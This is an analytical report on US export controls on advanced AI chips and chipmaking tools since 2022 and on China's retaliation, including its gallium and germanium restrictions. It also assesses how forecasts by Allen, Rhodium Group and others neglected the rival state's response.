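# State retaliation and counter-controls in forecasts of AI technology denial

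## How export controls, retaliation and fixed-response forecasts work

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines and software needed to make them. This is a policy of technology denial, which aims to keep a rival from getting a technology. Its main tool is the export control, a rule that bans firms from selling certain goods abroad or requires them to get a government licence first. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the country needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS.

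The success of such a policy depends partly on how the other side responds. China has since restricted exports of metals that chipmakers and arms makers need, put money into its own chip industry and steered its companies away from some American chips. Many forecasts of the controls' effect assumed China's policy would not change, or mentioned a response but left it out of the conclusion. To judge those forecasts, a reader needs to know where each government has leverage, which measures it can take, and how treating one side's policy as fixed makes a forecast wrong.

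### The chip supply chain

Engineers design AI chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which they use to lay out billions of transistors and to simulate and check the circuit. A factory, called a fab, then builds the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer. Lithography machines project the pattern of each layer with light, while other machines deposit material, etch it away, and clean and measure the wafer. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Japanese firms among the major suppliers of wafers and of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires.

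The processor also needs data fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks layers of memory close to the processor and, according to CSIS, is more than 130 times as fast as conventional memory. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that, so the stage that limits output can change within a year.

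Several of these stages are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that one state can cut off access to them. The market shares below come from *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's working paper that measures concentration from minerals up to AI models.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (Germany/US) | Three firms: 74% |
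| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | One firm: 100% |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Mainly TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan: 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Three firms: practically all |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | One firm: 90% |
| Rare-earth processing | Chinese refiners | China: 90% |
| Primary gallium | Chinese refiners | China: 99% |

The United States is strongest in design. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts its share of the design software market at 96%, using data from about 2021. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA also make much of the other equipment in a fab, but the EUV machines are Dutch and the most advanced fabs are mostly Taiwanese. Washington extends its controls to both through its foreign direct product rules, which put foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction if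 their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* gives the example of ASML, whose machines the US government claimed authority over until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. American leverage therefore depends partly on allies' cooperation. China's leverage is at the other end of the supply chain, in refining.

The harm from a cut-off depends on more than the supplier's market share. Akimitsu starts from the share of a product's cost that goes on one input, θ = p·x/C, where p is the input's price, x the quantity in each unit of the product and C the cost of that unit. For a small price change, the percentage rise in the product's cost is θ times the percentage rise in the input's price. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add roughly a tenth of one per cent to that cost.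 The danger is in the quantity, x, because a manufacturer who can get no gallium cannot make the product at any price. Stocks, substitutes and other refiners therefore matter more than the price does. Akimitsu also finds that the concentration comes more from processing capacity than from geology, so other states can weaken China's position over time by building refineries.

### US controls from October 2022 to November 2026

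The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers most of the rules. One of its main tools is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. Unless another source is cited, the entries up to September 2025 are based on *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress.

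- October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for equipment to make such chips. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) also lists a limit on "U.S. persons", who may no longer support the production of certain chips at fabs in China.
- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had built for China to fall just under the 2022 limits.
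- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, widens its claim over equipment made abroad and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration abandons it in May.
- April to August 2025: BIS imposes licence requirements on Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, and on design software. It lifts the software requirement in July and approves H20 sales by August, in return for 15% of the proceeds.
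- September 2025: BIS issues the Affiliates Rule, which extends controls to subsidiaries of listed companies. It suspends the rule that November, and Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
- January 2026: BIS begins to consider sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 to China case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the accompanying 25% tariff, which the government collects when the chips enter the United States for testing.
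- November 2026: A new rule covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

Until January 2025, the US kept tightening its export controls. By CSIS's count, the number of Chinese companies that the government added to the Entity List rose from an average of 50 a year in 2019–2022 to 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Since then the government has both tightened and loosened the controls, sometimes doing both within weeks. Anyone who forecast in 2022 what effect the controls would have by 2026 was therefore also predicting US policy, whether or not they said so.

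### China's legal means of reply

China had passed most of the relevant law before October 2022. In September 2020 its Ministry of Commerce issued rules for an Unreliable Entity List, which restricts named foreign companies' trade and investment in China. The ministry announced the first listings in February 2023. China added 11 US entities on 4 April 2025 and later suspended the measures against them. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports the latest extension of the suspension, from 10 November.

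The Export Control Law is the more important instrument for chips and minerals. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed it on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 1 December. It gave China a single statute for a field previously covered by six regulations, and CSIS describes it as modelled heavily on the American system. Exporters need a licence for any item on the control list. The government can also name particular foreign buyers, as it did in April 2025, when it barred exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 16 US entities. It has also suspended that ban, and extended the suspension by two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The clause most relevant to a forecaster allows China to take equivalent measures against any country that abuses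 export controls in a way that endangers China's security and interests.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. It lets ministries sanction foreign individuals and organisations, for example by freezing their assets or refusing them entry. Because it targets particular people and organisations, it affects the supply of materials less than the Export Control Law does.

In November 2024, China's Ministry of Commerce announced a new export regime for dual-use goods, including critical minerals. Nath and Bean, in *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls*, place it just before the ministry's 3 December ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. China had already required licences for gallium and germanium for more than a year, so the 2024 regime consolidated an existing practice.

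An analyst in October 2022 could thus have read in a published statute that China might answer export controls in kind, but not how likely that was. China had often applied economic pressure informally before then, with no sanctions order that an outsider could point to. In a dispute over an American missile defence system in South Korea, for example, Chinese authorities closed supermarkets owned by the Korean company Lotte, citing fire safety.

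### Counter-controls, self-supply and refusing to buy

Retaliation is a measure that a state takes to punish another state's measure or to deter the next one. A counter-control is retaliation in the form of an export control on something the other side needs, such as a licensing rule on gallium. It can start to have an effect within weeks, and the government that imposed it can suspend it just as quickly, which makes it useful in bargaining. It does not directly replace the chips that China cannot buy.

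A state that can no longer rely on buying a product abroad turns to self-supply, paying to have the product made at home. This takes years, and the effort may outlast the control that prompted it. When the United States briefly restricted design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies, and CSIS reports that the urgency remained after Washington lifted the restriction. Self-supply is not always retaliation, since a government may want it whatever its rival does. China set itself the goal of a world-leading semiconductor industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. Only the effort added since those controls counts as a response to them, and nobody can directly observe how much China would have spent without them.

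A state can also restrict purchases of the other side's goods. After Washington approved the H20 in 2025, Chinese regulators raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such a restriction reduces the compute (processing capacity for training and running AI models) available to China in the short run, but it reserves customers for Chinese chipmakers. China can also use it to press for access to better chips. The same restriction may be both industrial policy and retaliation, and outsiders often cannot tell how much of each.

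### The fixed-response forecast

A fixed-response forecast is a forecast of a policy's effect that assumes the rival's own policy stays as it was. Four symbols are enough to show what this leaves out:

- *a* is the policy, for instance the controls of October 2022.
- *r* is the rival's response, which may combine several measures.
- *r₀* is the case in which the rival changes nothing.
- *Y* is the outcome of interest, for instance China's compute in 2027.

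The fixed-response forecast reports

E[Y | a, r₀],

the expected (probability-weighted average) value of *Y* given that the first state adopts the policy and the rival carries on as before. A full forecast considers every response the rival might make. It multiplies the expected outcome under each one by the probability of that response given the policy, and adds up the results:

E[Y | a] = Σᵣ P(r | a) · E[Y | a, r].

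The probabilities sum to one, so subtracting the fixed-response forecast from the full one leaves

error = Σᵣ P(r | a) · (E[Y | a, r] − E[Y | a, r₀]).

Each possible response contributes its effect on *Y*, weighted by its probability, to the forecast error. An unlikely response with a large effect can therefore add more to the error than a likely one that barely affects *Y*. Effects can also cancel. Refusing American chips lowers China's compute at first, but self-supply raises it later, so the errors for 2024 and 2030 may have opposite signs.

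A fixed-response forecast is a legitimate estimate of what the controls would do if China changed nothing, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction of what will happen. Even the conditional estimate requires a careful choice of *r₀*. China was already subsidising its chip industry in 2022, so "no change" has to include those subsidies. Setting them to zero understates what China would have built anyway, while counting all later spending as a response overstates the effect of the controls.

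The choice of *Y* matters just as much. A Chinese ban on gallium exports does not give China a single extra AI chip. If *Y* is the cost of the policy to American industry, the ban enters the calculation at once. If *Y* is China's compute, the ban matters mainly because it may lead Washington to change *a*. This later move is the second-round response: what the first state does after its rival has responded, including withdrawing its own measure. Writing *a′* for the policy after that move, each term in the full forecast contains a further average,

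E[Y | a, r] = Σₐ′ P(a′ | a, r) · E[Y | a, r, a′].

In the summer of 2025, BIS dropped its licence requirement for design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for US firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. A forecaster who correctly predicted the Chinese restriction but assumed the American one would stay in place would have got the outcome wrong.

Economists know the general form of this problem as the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. For example, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment can look stable in past data and still disappear when a government tries to exploit it, since firms and workers come to expect the higher inflation. Similarly, figures on how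 much Chinese companies relied on foreign chips before 2022 describe companies that expected to be able to go on buying them. Lucas was writing about many separate households and firms adapting to a policy, whereas a government can also try to make its rival abandon the policy. He also thought that responses might be predictable when policy follows a rule that everyone understands, but would be unsystematic when policy changes through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, a description that fits the American controls since 2025 rather well. Past data alone therefore cannot supply P(r | a), and forecasters also have to judge what the Chinese government wants and what it thinks Washington will do next.

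## What forecasts of the October 2022 chip controls said about China's response

Analysts began publishing forecasts within days of the controls. Critics say these analysts worked out what the United States could withhold from China but forgot that China could withhold something in return. A forecast can treat a possible response in one of four ways.

- Response absent. The author does not discuss it, so the forecast assumes *r₀*, the case in which the rival changes nothing.
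- Response considered and judged weak. The author gives reasons why the rival will not respond in this way, or why it would matter little.
- Response listed but not carried into the conclusion. The author names the possibility, then reaches a verdict that would read the same without it.
- Response built into the conclusion. The verdict depends on what the rival is likely to do.

A forecast is a fixed-response forecast if its author leaves a response out, or lists it and then ignores it. An author who considers the response and judges it weak has made a full forecast, though it may turn out wrong. One text can treat some responses the first way and others the second. The authors discussed here all considered self-supply and evasion, but they gave much less attention to counter-controls.

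### Self-supply and evasion

Gregory Allen, who directed an AI governance project at the think tank CSIS, published *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* there within a week of the controls. He described four "chokeholds" that cut China off from advanced AI chips, the software to design them, the machines to make them and the components to build those machines. After the chip ban became public on 1 September, critics objected that it would send Chinese customers to Chinese designers, who would then grow large enough to compete. Allen thought this reasoning sound, but he argued that the other three chokeholds addressed the problem, because a Chinese designer with plenty of customers would still lack the software and a factory able to make its chips.

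His main prediction concerned the performance limits that define a forbidden chip. The Biden administration intended to hold them constant, so Allen expected the gap to grow "as the world advances and China remains stuck behind". Let *F(t)* be the performance of the best chip on sale elsewhere in year *t*, *L* the best that Washington lets China buy, *D(t)* the best that China can make, and *S(t)* the best that it can smuggle in or rent abroad. The gap is then

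G(t) = F(t) / max{L, D(t), S(t)}.

If *L* stays fixed and neither *D* nor *S* rises above it, the gap grows as fast as *F* does. Were *F* to double every two years, the best foreign chip would be four times as fast as China's best after four years. (The formula compares single chips and ignores how many of them China can get.)

The prediction depended on China's own efforts failing, and Allen devoted much of the paper to why they would struggle. He wrote that Washington expected China to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, hack American companies and set up networks of shell companies. He also imagined Chinese cloud companies buying 10% more chips than they needed for their data centres abroad and smuggling the surplus home.

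In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (December 2022), Martijn Rasser, of the Center for a New American Security, and Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, accepted that the controls would strengthen Beijing's wish to make its own chips. But they did not believe that China could "will its way to autarky". They argued that China had missed the targets it set in 2015, that corruption had held the industry back, and that money alone would not buy the missing skills and components. They also pointed out that no American or allied rule stopped Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad unless the supplier knew it would be used for weapons of mass destruction.

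Both texts warn about older chips, which cars, household appliances and some weapons still use. Allen noted that China's share of world chipmaking capacity had risen from 9% in 2011 to 16% in 2021, mostly in these older types, and that even a shortage of simple chips can do great economic damage. Rasser and Wolf feared that China would undercut its competitors on price until other countries depended on it. All three expected China to try hard to supply itself and evade the controls, but to fall short.

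### Counter-controls

Allen's warning about older chips concerned leverage that China might acquire later. His 2022 paper does not discuss China restricting exports of something the United States already bought from it. The omission matters because *L* is a political choice, and Chinese counter-controls might persuade Washington to raise it. The administration intended to hold *L* constant, but Washington lowered it in 2023 and later relaxed it. Whatever the reasons for those decisions, a forecast that relied on *L* needed to consider what could change it.

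Jeff Moon, a former assistant US trade representative for China, examined retaliation in more detail that autumn in *China's retaliation playbook can't meet the US export control challenge*, an article in The Hill. He concluded that the playbook "provides no obvious response". In earlier disputes, he wrote, China had three aims: to inflict proportionate pain, to avoid harming itself, and to be able to deny that it was retaliating. He argued that the chip controls made all three hard to achieve. A boycott of American chip companies would deprive China of chips it needed, Washington could respond by tightening the controls, and the Chinese public might demand visible retaliation.

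A few paragraphs later, however, Moon called rare earths "the obvious candidate" for a suspension of exports. He thought this would be the most effective of China's passive options, which also included refusing to hold talks or to act on routine business. He added that allied governments had taken steps to depend less on China for rare earths since it cut off supplies to Japan in 2010. The active options he listed included courting America's allies, boycotts, and legal measures such as the Export Control Law, which he noted authorises China to block exports of key products. He doubted that China could retaliate without coming off worse.

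*Freeze-in-Place*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group that October, lists "Beijing has few retaliatory options" among its main findings. The firm's analysts argued that restricting rare earths would push customers to find other suppliers, much as Europe was rushing to replace Russian energy, and would hurt Chinese exports when the economy was already struggling. China also had laws for punishing companies that complied with American sanctions, but using them would drive away foreign investors it still needed. The analysts expected an incremental response, with delays to mergers, pressure on American companies in China and campaigns to replace American suppliers.

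Rhodium Group also estimated that the controls would cost American makers of chip equipment $1.4–3 billion in annual sales, or $4.6–5.2 billion if Washington extended the controls to foreign-owned fabs in China. Rhodium considered retaliation in its text, but neither estimate includes the cost of any Chinese measure, so the numbers alone amount to a fixed-response forecast.

Near the end of their article, Rasser and Wolf wrote that Beijing could harass American businesspeople, increase industrial espionage or restrict rare earths, though they thought the last unlikely "because it would be highly escalatory". They concluded that the administration would largely achieve its aims, and that success depended above all on enforcement and on the allies. That conclusion would be the same without the passage on Beijing's options. This is defensible if the only question is how well China will make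 chips, since a shortage of rare earths in America does not help a Chinese fab. But they were also judging whether Washington had been right to act when it did, and that depends partly on how much Chinese retaliation could harm American industry, even if retaliation was unlikely.

Most of these authors thought using the rare-earth chokepoint would be self-defeating because customers would leave. This is a good argument about the long run, but it also applies to the American controls, which gave China a stronger reason to replace American technology. Allen discussed this trade-off the following spring in CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*. He thought it mattered less for the American controls because China was already trying as hard as it could to supply itself, so Washington had little dependence left to preserve by holding back. Beijing could have reasoned the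 same way about rare earths. If the allies were already looking for other suppliers, as Moon wrote, China's leverage would shrink even if Beijing never used it.

Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who had also worked at the Pentagon, opposed the controls in an article for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. On 14 October, Collier (2022) presented Bateman's case alongside Allen's in *Xi Jinping's tough choices in the chip wars*. In Collier's summary, Bateman thought the policy a mistake partly because it would strain relations with allies, might bring Chinese reprisals against South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, and would raise tension as Washington added further measures. The summary gives little indication of how likely each of these dangers was. Bateman also predicted that Washington's mindset "all but guarantees a continued march toward broad-based technological decoupling", in a passage quoted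 by the partisan website Geopolitical Economy Report. That prediction fits American policy up to January 2025 better than the mixture of tightening and loosening since.

Soon after the October 2022 controls, Collier remarked that nobody had yet analyzed China's likely economic and political response in detail.

### The quiet first months

China's conduct in late 2022 seemed to support those who expected little retaliation. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, a newsletter article from the second week of the controls, called the response "surprisingly muted so far". The foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and said the policy would backfire. Chinese commentators wrote mostly about industry. A widely read account on the social network WeChat advised Chinese fabs to go back to older types of chip, expand quickly and buy Chinese machines, a course much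 like the one feared by Allen and by Rasser and Wolf. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, thought China's best response was to concentrate on its own development.

By mid-December China had filed a case at the World Trade Organization and done little else in public. This was out of character. In 2020 it had answered Australia's call for an inquiry into the origin of Covid-19 with duties and bans on more than $1.3 billion of goods. "It is a puzzle," Scott Kennedy of CSIS said in South China Morning Post's *Normally bellicose China's meek response to US chip restrictions raises eyebrows*. The analysts whom the newspaper interviewed offered several explanations:

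- The leadership was busy. The controls came a week before a party congress, and protests and a wave of Covid-19 infections followed. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, added that Beijing might not want a public quarrel before a planned visit by the US secretary of state.
- Officials and companies disagreed. Kennedy had just been in Beijing and heard widely differing views of what China should do.
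- China had little leverage. It needed the chips, so closing its market to American chip companies would hurt China most. A ban on rare earths and other minerals was a "sledgehammer option" that might bring tougher American controls. Moon thought that hitting back would probably be self-defeating.

A busy or divided government may retaliate once it has time or has reached agreement, while one without leverage may never retaliate. Observers could not tell which of these explanations was right from two months without retaliation, though it was easy to read that period as evidence of weakness.

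Two more careful observers allowed for retaliation that was delayed or unannounced. ChinaTalk warned that a tepid response in October did not rule out a stronger one later. Foreign companies had voiced concern about forced labour in Xinjiang in September 2020, and a ban on imports from the region followed in January 2021, but the large Chinese campaign against the companies began only that April. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told the South China Morning Post that China was "taking a quiet approach". She thought it very likely that Chinese regulators would delay Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower until the deal expired, without admitting a political motive. Allen reported that by the following spring China was slowing or blocking nearly every merger that involved an American chip company, which would not appear in a list of announced sanctions.

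### Xi Jinping's speech of April 2020

Evidence about China's intentions had been public for two years by October 2022. On 10 April 2020 Xi Jinping spoke to the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, a senior party body, about the weaknesses that the pandemic had exposed in China's supply chains. He wanted at least one alternative source for every important product, and he wanted other countries to depend more on China, as a deterrent.

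The party journal *Qiushi* published the speech on 31 October 2020, two weeks after China passed its Export Control Law. Foreign coverage had appeared by 2 November, when TechCentral carried a Bloomberg report with a passage on deterrence and the newsletter writer Bill Bishop discussed the speech in *Xi's April speech; Ant Financial gets a regulatory reminder; Census begins* (2020).

In Chinese, the key sentence of Xi (2020), *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*, reads more naturally as a call for a strong ability to counter and deter foreigners who artificially cut off supply to China. Bloomberg read it this way, as did Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose introduction to its translation of the speech describes the aim as dissuading other countries from trade wars with China. The English version,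 in which China should form "deterrent capabilities based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners", makes it sound as though China planned to cut off supply first.

The Chinese wording is the more useful of the two for a forecaster because it ties the countermeasure to a foreign government cutting China off, which the October 2022 controls did. It is direct evidence about *P(r | a)*, the probability of a response given the policy.

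Xi's speech is limited evidence, though. He named high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment. He did not mention rare earths or gallium as a means of pressure, and elsewhere in the speech he condemned the use of supply chains as weapons. Leaders also announce many aims they never achieve. A careful reader in October 2022 could have concluded that China wanted the ability to answer a cut-off in kind and had a law that allowed it, but would have had to guess which goods China would restrict, when it would act and how much harm to its own exporters it would accept. Allen, Moon, and Rasser and Wolf did not use the speech in their 2022 forecasts. Allen quoted it in 2023, in the English version that suggests China would move first.

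### Forecasts after China's first measures

Allen's spring 2023 paper considerably revised his first. This time he discussed retaliation at length, including the blocked mergers and a security review of the American memory maker Micron. He argued that many commentators had confused ends with means. In his view, China wanted to keep the benefits of AI and chips, and it would retaliate to deter the next American measure. He also judged that China was more willing than in earlier disputes to hurt the United States, even if doing so caused China some harm.

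That last observation weakens the argument that China is unlikely to respond in ways that hurt itself. Allen still concluded that China had "few good options", and he thought it had so far judged that restricting rare earths would do more harm than good. He had earlier left counter-controls out, but now he considered them and judged them weak.

Rhodium's analysts changed their minds further. By the time Washington tightened its controls on 17 October 2023, China had barred some of Micron's products and announced restrictions on gallium and germanium. Restrictions on graphite, a battery material, soon followed. Rhodium Group's *All In* said that "Chinese retribution is on full display" but noted that these measures "did little to temper" American policy. It described the new controls as a bet that Washington could contain a worsening cycle of retaliation through diplomacy, and suggested that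 Washington's confidence might be premature. It also asked whether Beijing would retaliate more aggressively if the controls began to hurt China's leading technology companies.

This forecast includes China's response in its conclusion, but the analysts were less exact about what form it would take. They knew that China had leverage over materials, but they thought the companies most at risk were foreign technology firms that had strong Chinese competitors and might face product bans, and companies that relied on cloud services. They were also writing after China had acted, which made its response much easier to forecast than it had been a year earlier.

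### How far the charge holds

The table sorts the forecasts by how each treats the two kinds of response. "Retaliation" here includes counter-controls.

| Forecast | Self-supply and evasion | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Allen, October 2022 | Judged weak | Absent |
| Bateman, October 2022, as Collier summarises him | Judged weak | Built into the conclusion |
| Rhodium Group, October 2022 | Judged weak | Judged weak; absent from the cost estimates |
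| Moon, autumn 2022 | Judged to change little | Judged weak |
| Rasser and Wolf, December 2022 | Judged weak | Listed, not carried into the conclusion |
| Allen, spring 2023 | Judged weak | Judged weak |
| Rhodium Group, October 2023 | Built into the conclusion | Built into the conclusion |

The criticism that forecasters overlooked retaliation applies to Allen's first paper, at least on counter-controls, and partly to Rasser and Wolf. Moon and Rhodium did examine retaliation but underestimated it. The usual mistake was to expect almost no retaliation because it would hurt China.

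Moon correctly identified the means of retaliation, and ChinaTalk was right not to read much into China's quiet in October. Lu correctly predicted how the first retaliation would work. Rhodium's first note was a good guide to the next six months, when China did delay mergers and pressure an American company. Its claim that China had "few retaliatory options" holds up much less well over a longer period. Liu (2025) writes in *China's Long Economic War* that China's responses "continually surprised hawks in Washington" for much of 2025.

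None of these forecasts included a probability or a date, so they are hard to score. Suppose that "unlikely" in Rasser and Wolf's article meant a 10% chance of rare-earth restrictions in any one year. The chance over three years would then be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so restrictions within that period would not be very surprising. China did restrict seven rare earths in April 2025, 28 months after the article. But according to Liu, this was a response to threatened tariffs, whereas China's December 2024 ban on metal exports was a response to new chip controls. It is therefore debatable whether the April restrictions count against a forecast about chip controls.

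A handful of prominent texts is not a representative sample of all forecasts. These are in English, mostly by people in or close to Washington, and easy to find because many people read them. Bold claims attract readers, so well-known forecasts may be more confident than the average. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with the Cold War controls on the Soviet Union, collects similarly optimistic statements from officials and the press, but quotations chosen to illustrate optimism cannot show how common it was. Others did raise the question of retaliation. Soon after the announcement, the newsletter ChinaTalk recorded a panel, *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, with "How Beijing might strike back" on its agenda.

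Companies' internal forecasts, government intelligence assessments and most work in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Dutch are missing too. To measure how common the blind spot was, a researcher would have to collect every forecast from a fixed period that met criteria set in advance, then have several people classify each one without knowing what China later did.

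## China's gallium and germanium restrictions, 2023 to 2026

China started its mineral controls with gallium and germanium, two metals that the world uses in small quantities. Analysts writing about such controls in 2022 had mostly been thinking of rare earths. China began requiring licences to export the two metals in August 2023 and banned sales of them to the United States in December 2024. In November 2025 it suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 but kept the licensing rules.

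### Two by-product metals

AI processors are silicon chips, and gallium matters more for chips that handle radio signals, light or high voltages. Manufacturers use gallium arsenide in amplifiers for mobile phones and lasers for sensors, and gallium nitride in military radars and the power electronics of electric cars and data centres. Schnebele (2026) notes in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheet, that many defence uses have no effective substitute for either compound. Germanium is used in infrared lenses, satellite solar cells and the cores of optical fibres, where it raises the refractive index.

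Gallium and germanium are both byproducts. Most gallium comes from the liquid that refiners use to turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. Germanium comes mainly from the residues of zinc smelting and from coal ash. Refineries set their output by the demand for aluminium or zinc, so a higher gallium price does not by itself produce much more gallium. Recovery equipment has to be installed first, and CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* (2025) points out that this adds complexity and risk for a Western alumina refinery in return for a tiny fraction of its revenue.

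China built its position in gallium through its aluminium industry. As the country became the largest aluminium producer, the state encouraged refiners to add gallium equipment, and their output flooded the market from about 2010. Most foreign producers gave up, including those in Kazakhstan in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. One Chinese company, Sunresin, makes up to 90% of the resin that extracts gallium most cheaply, according to CSIS.

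China's share of germanium is smaller and harder to establish. *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, published in March 2026 by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, puts it at about 60% of world production. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a report for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, puts China's share of refining at 92%. Both figures are hard to check because most producers do not publish their output.

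### From licences to a ban

On 3 July 2023 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that from 1 August exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence and would have to disclose who would use the metal and for what. Chinese customs data suggest that the rule targeted particular countries, although the ministry said it did not. Wachtmeister found that recorded exports of both metals to the United States and the Netherlands stopped when the rule took effect and did not resume, while Japan and Germany began receiving shipments again within months. China did not officially announce the American cut-off until sixteen months after it began.

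China extended the licensing system to graphite in December 2023 and to antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants, in September 2024. On 3 December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to the United States. The order also forbade anyone in other countries to pass these goods on to American buyers. A month later the ministry added gallium extraction technology to its control list, which made it harder for other countries to start producing the metal.

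### Chip controls as the trigger

Wachtmeister divides China's mineral controls into two waves. He sees the 2023 and 2024 measures primarily as a response to American restrictions on chips and computing, and the 2025 measures as part of the wider tariff war.

The dates are the best evidence for this. Washington tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, and China announced the graphite licences three days later. Washington tightened them again on 2 December 2024, and China announced the ban the next day. President Trump's new tariffs on China did not begin until February 2025. He had won the election by December, so expected tariffs may have been part of China's motive, but they do not explain why it acted on that particular day.

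Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) reports that new regulations under China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2024, and that China used them for the ban two days later. Beijing had probably prepared the measure in advance and was waiting for an occasion.

The case for retaliation is weaker for the other steps. The July 2023 announcement came nine months after the first American controls, though only four months after the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join them. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* (2024) describes the December 2024 ban as the first direct response to a technology restriction. Wachtmeister's timeline lists no new American measure in the months before the antimony announcement. The choice of countries is also ambiguous. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that China can no longer buy, but it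 had also been the main destination for China's raw gallium, so China may have cut it off to prevent resale. Japan had also restricted chip equipment, yet it continued to receive gallium.

China may also have had industrial reasons for the restrictions. On average, exports of raw gallium were 66% lower from January 2024 to October 2025 than in the eighteen months before the controls, but exports of worked gallium were only 4% lower. This pattern favours manufacturers in China, who can buy the raw metal more cheaply than their foreign competitors. An industrial motive could explain which goods China restricted, but not why it twice imposed restrictions within days of a new chip rule.

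### The US Geological Survey's estimate

USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (November 2024) estimates what it would cost the American economy if China's net exports of these metals stopped completely for a year. This scenario is broader than the ban China imposed that December, which applied only to sales to the United States.

The model first calculates how the market outside China would adjust. Let *m* be the new price divided by the old one, and let *s* be the lost supply as a share of earlier consumption outside China, after users have drawn on their stocks. For gallium,

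s = m⁰·⁴⁰ − m⁻⁰·⁵³.

The exponents are elasticities, which the USGS estimated from past prices and quantities. When the price rises by 1%, other producers supply about 0.40% more and buyers use about 0.53% less. The price has to rise until the extra supply and lower use together make up for the loss.

If all Chinese exports stop, the gallium price rises to about 2.6 times its old level. Consumption outside China then falls by 1 − 2.6⁻⁰·⁵³, or about 40%. The other term, 2.6⁰·⁴⁰, is about 1.47, so producers elsewhere would have to supply extra gallium equal to almost half of earlier consumption. The USGS was counting partly on idle plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, but acknowledged that it did not know how soon they could restart. According to Schnebele's figures, none of them produced primary gallium in 2025.

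In the model, germanium supply is disrupted much less than gallium supply because other countries produce more germanium and hold larger stocks of it. Those stocks alone could replace 58% of China's net exports. If China stopped exporting germanium completely, the price would rise by only 26% and consumption outside China would fall by 5.5%.

The second stage uses a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another. The model assumes that the United States loses the same share of its metal as every other country outside China. It then finds the pattern of production that is possible with the remaining metal and differs least from the old one, by minimising the sum of the squared changes. Firms that use the metal directly also absorb its higher price.

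| Metal cut off for one year | Loss of US GDP | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The gallium loss equals 0.013% of American GDP. CSIS later cited the study as projecting an $8 billion loss, which is near the top of its range and more than twice its central estimate.

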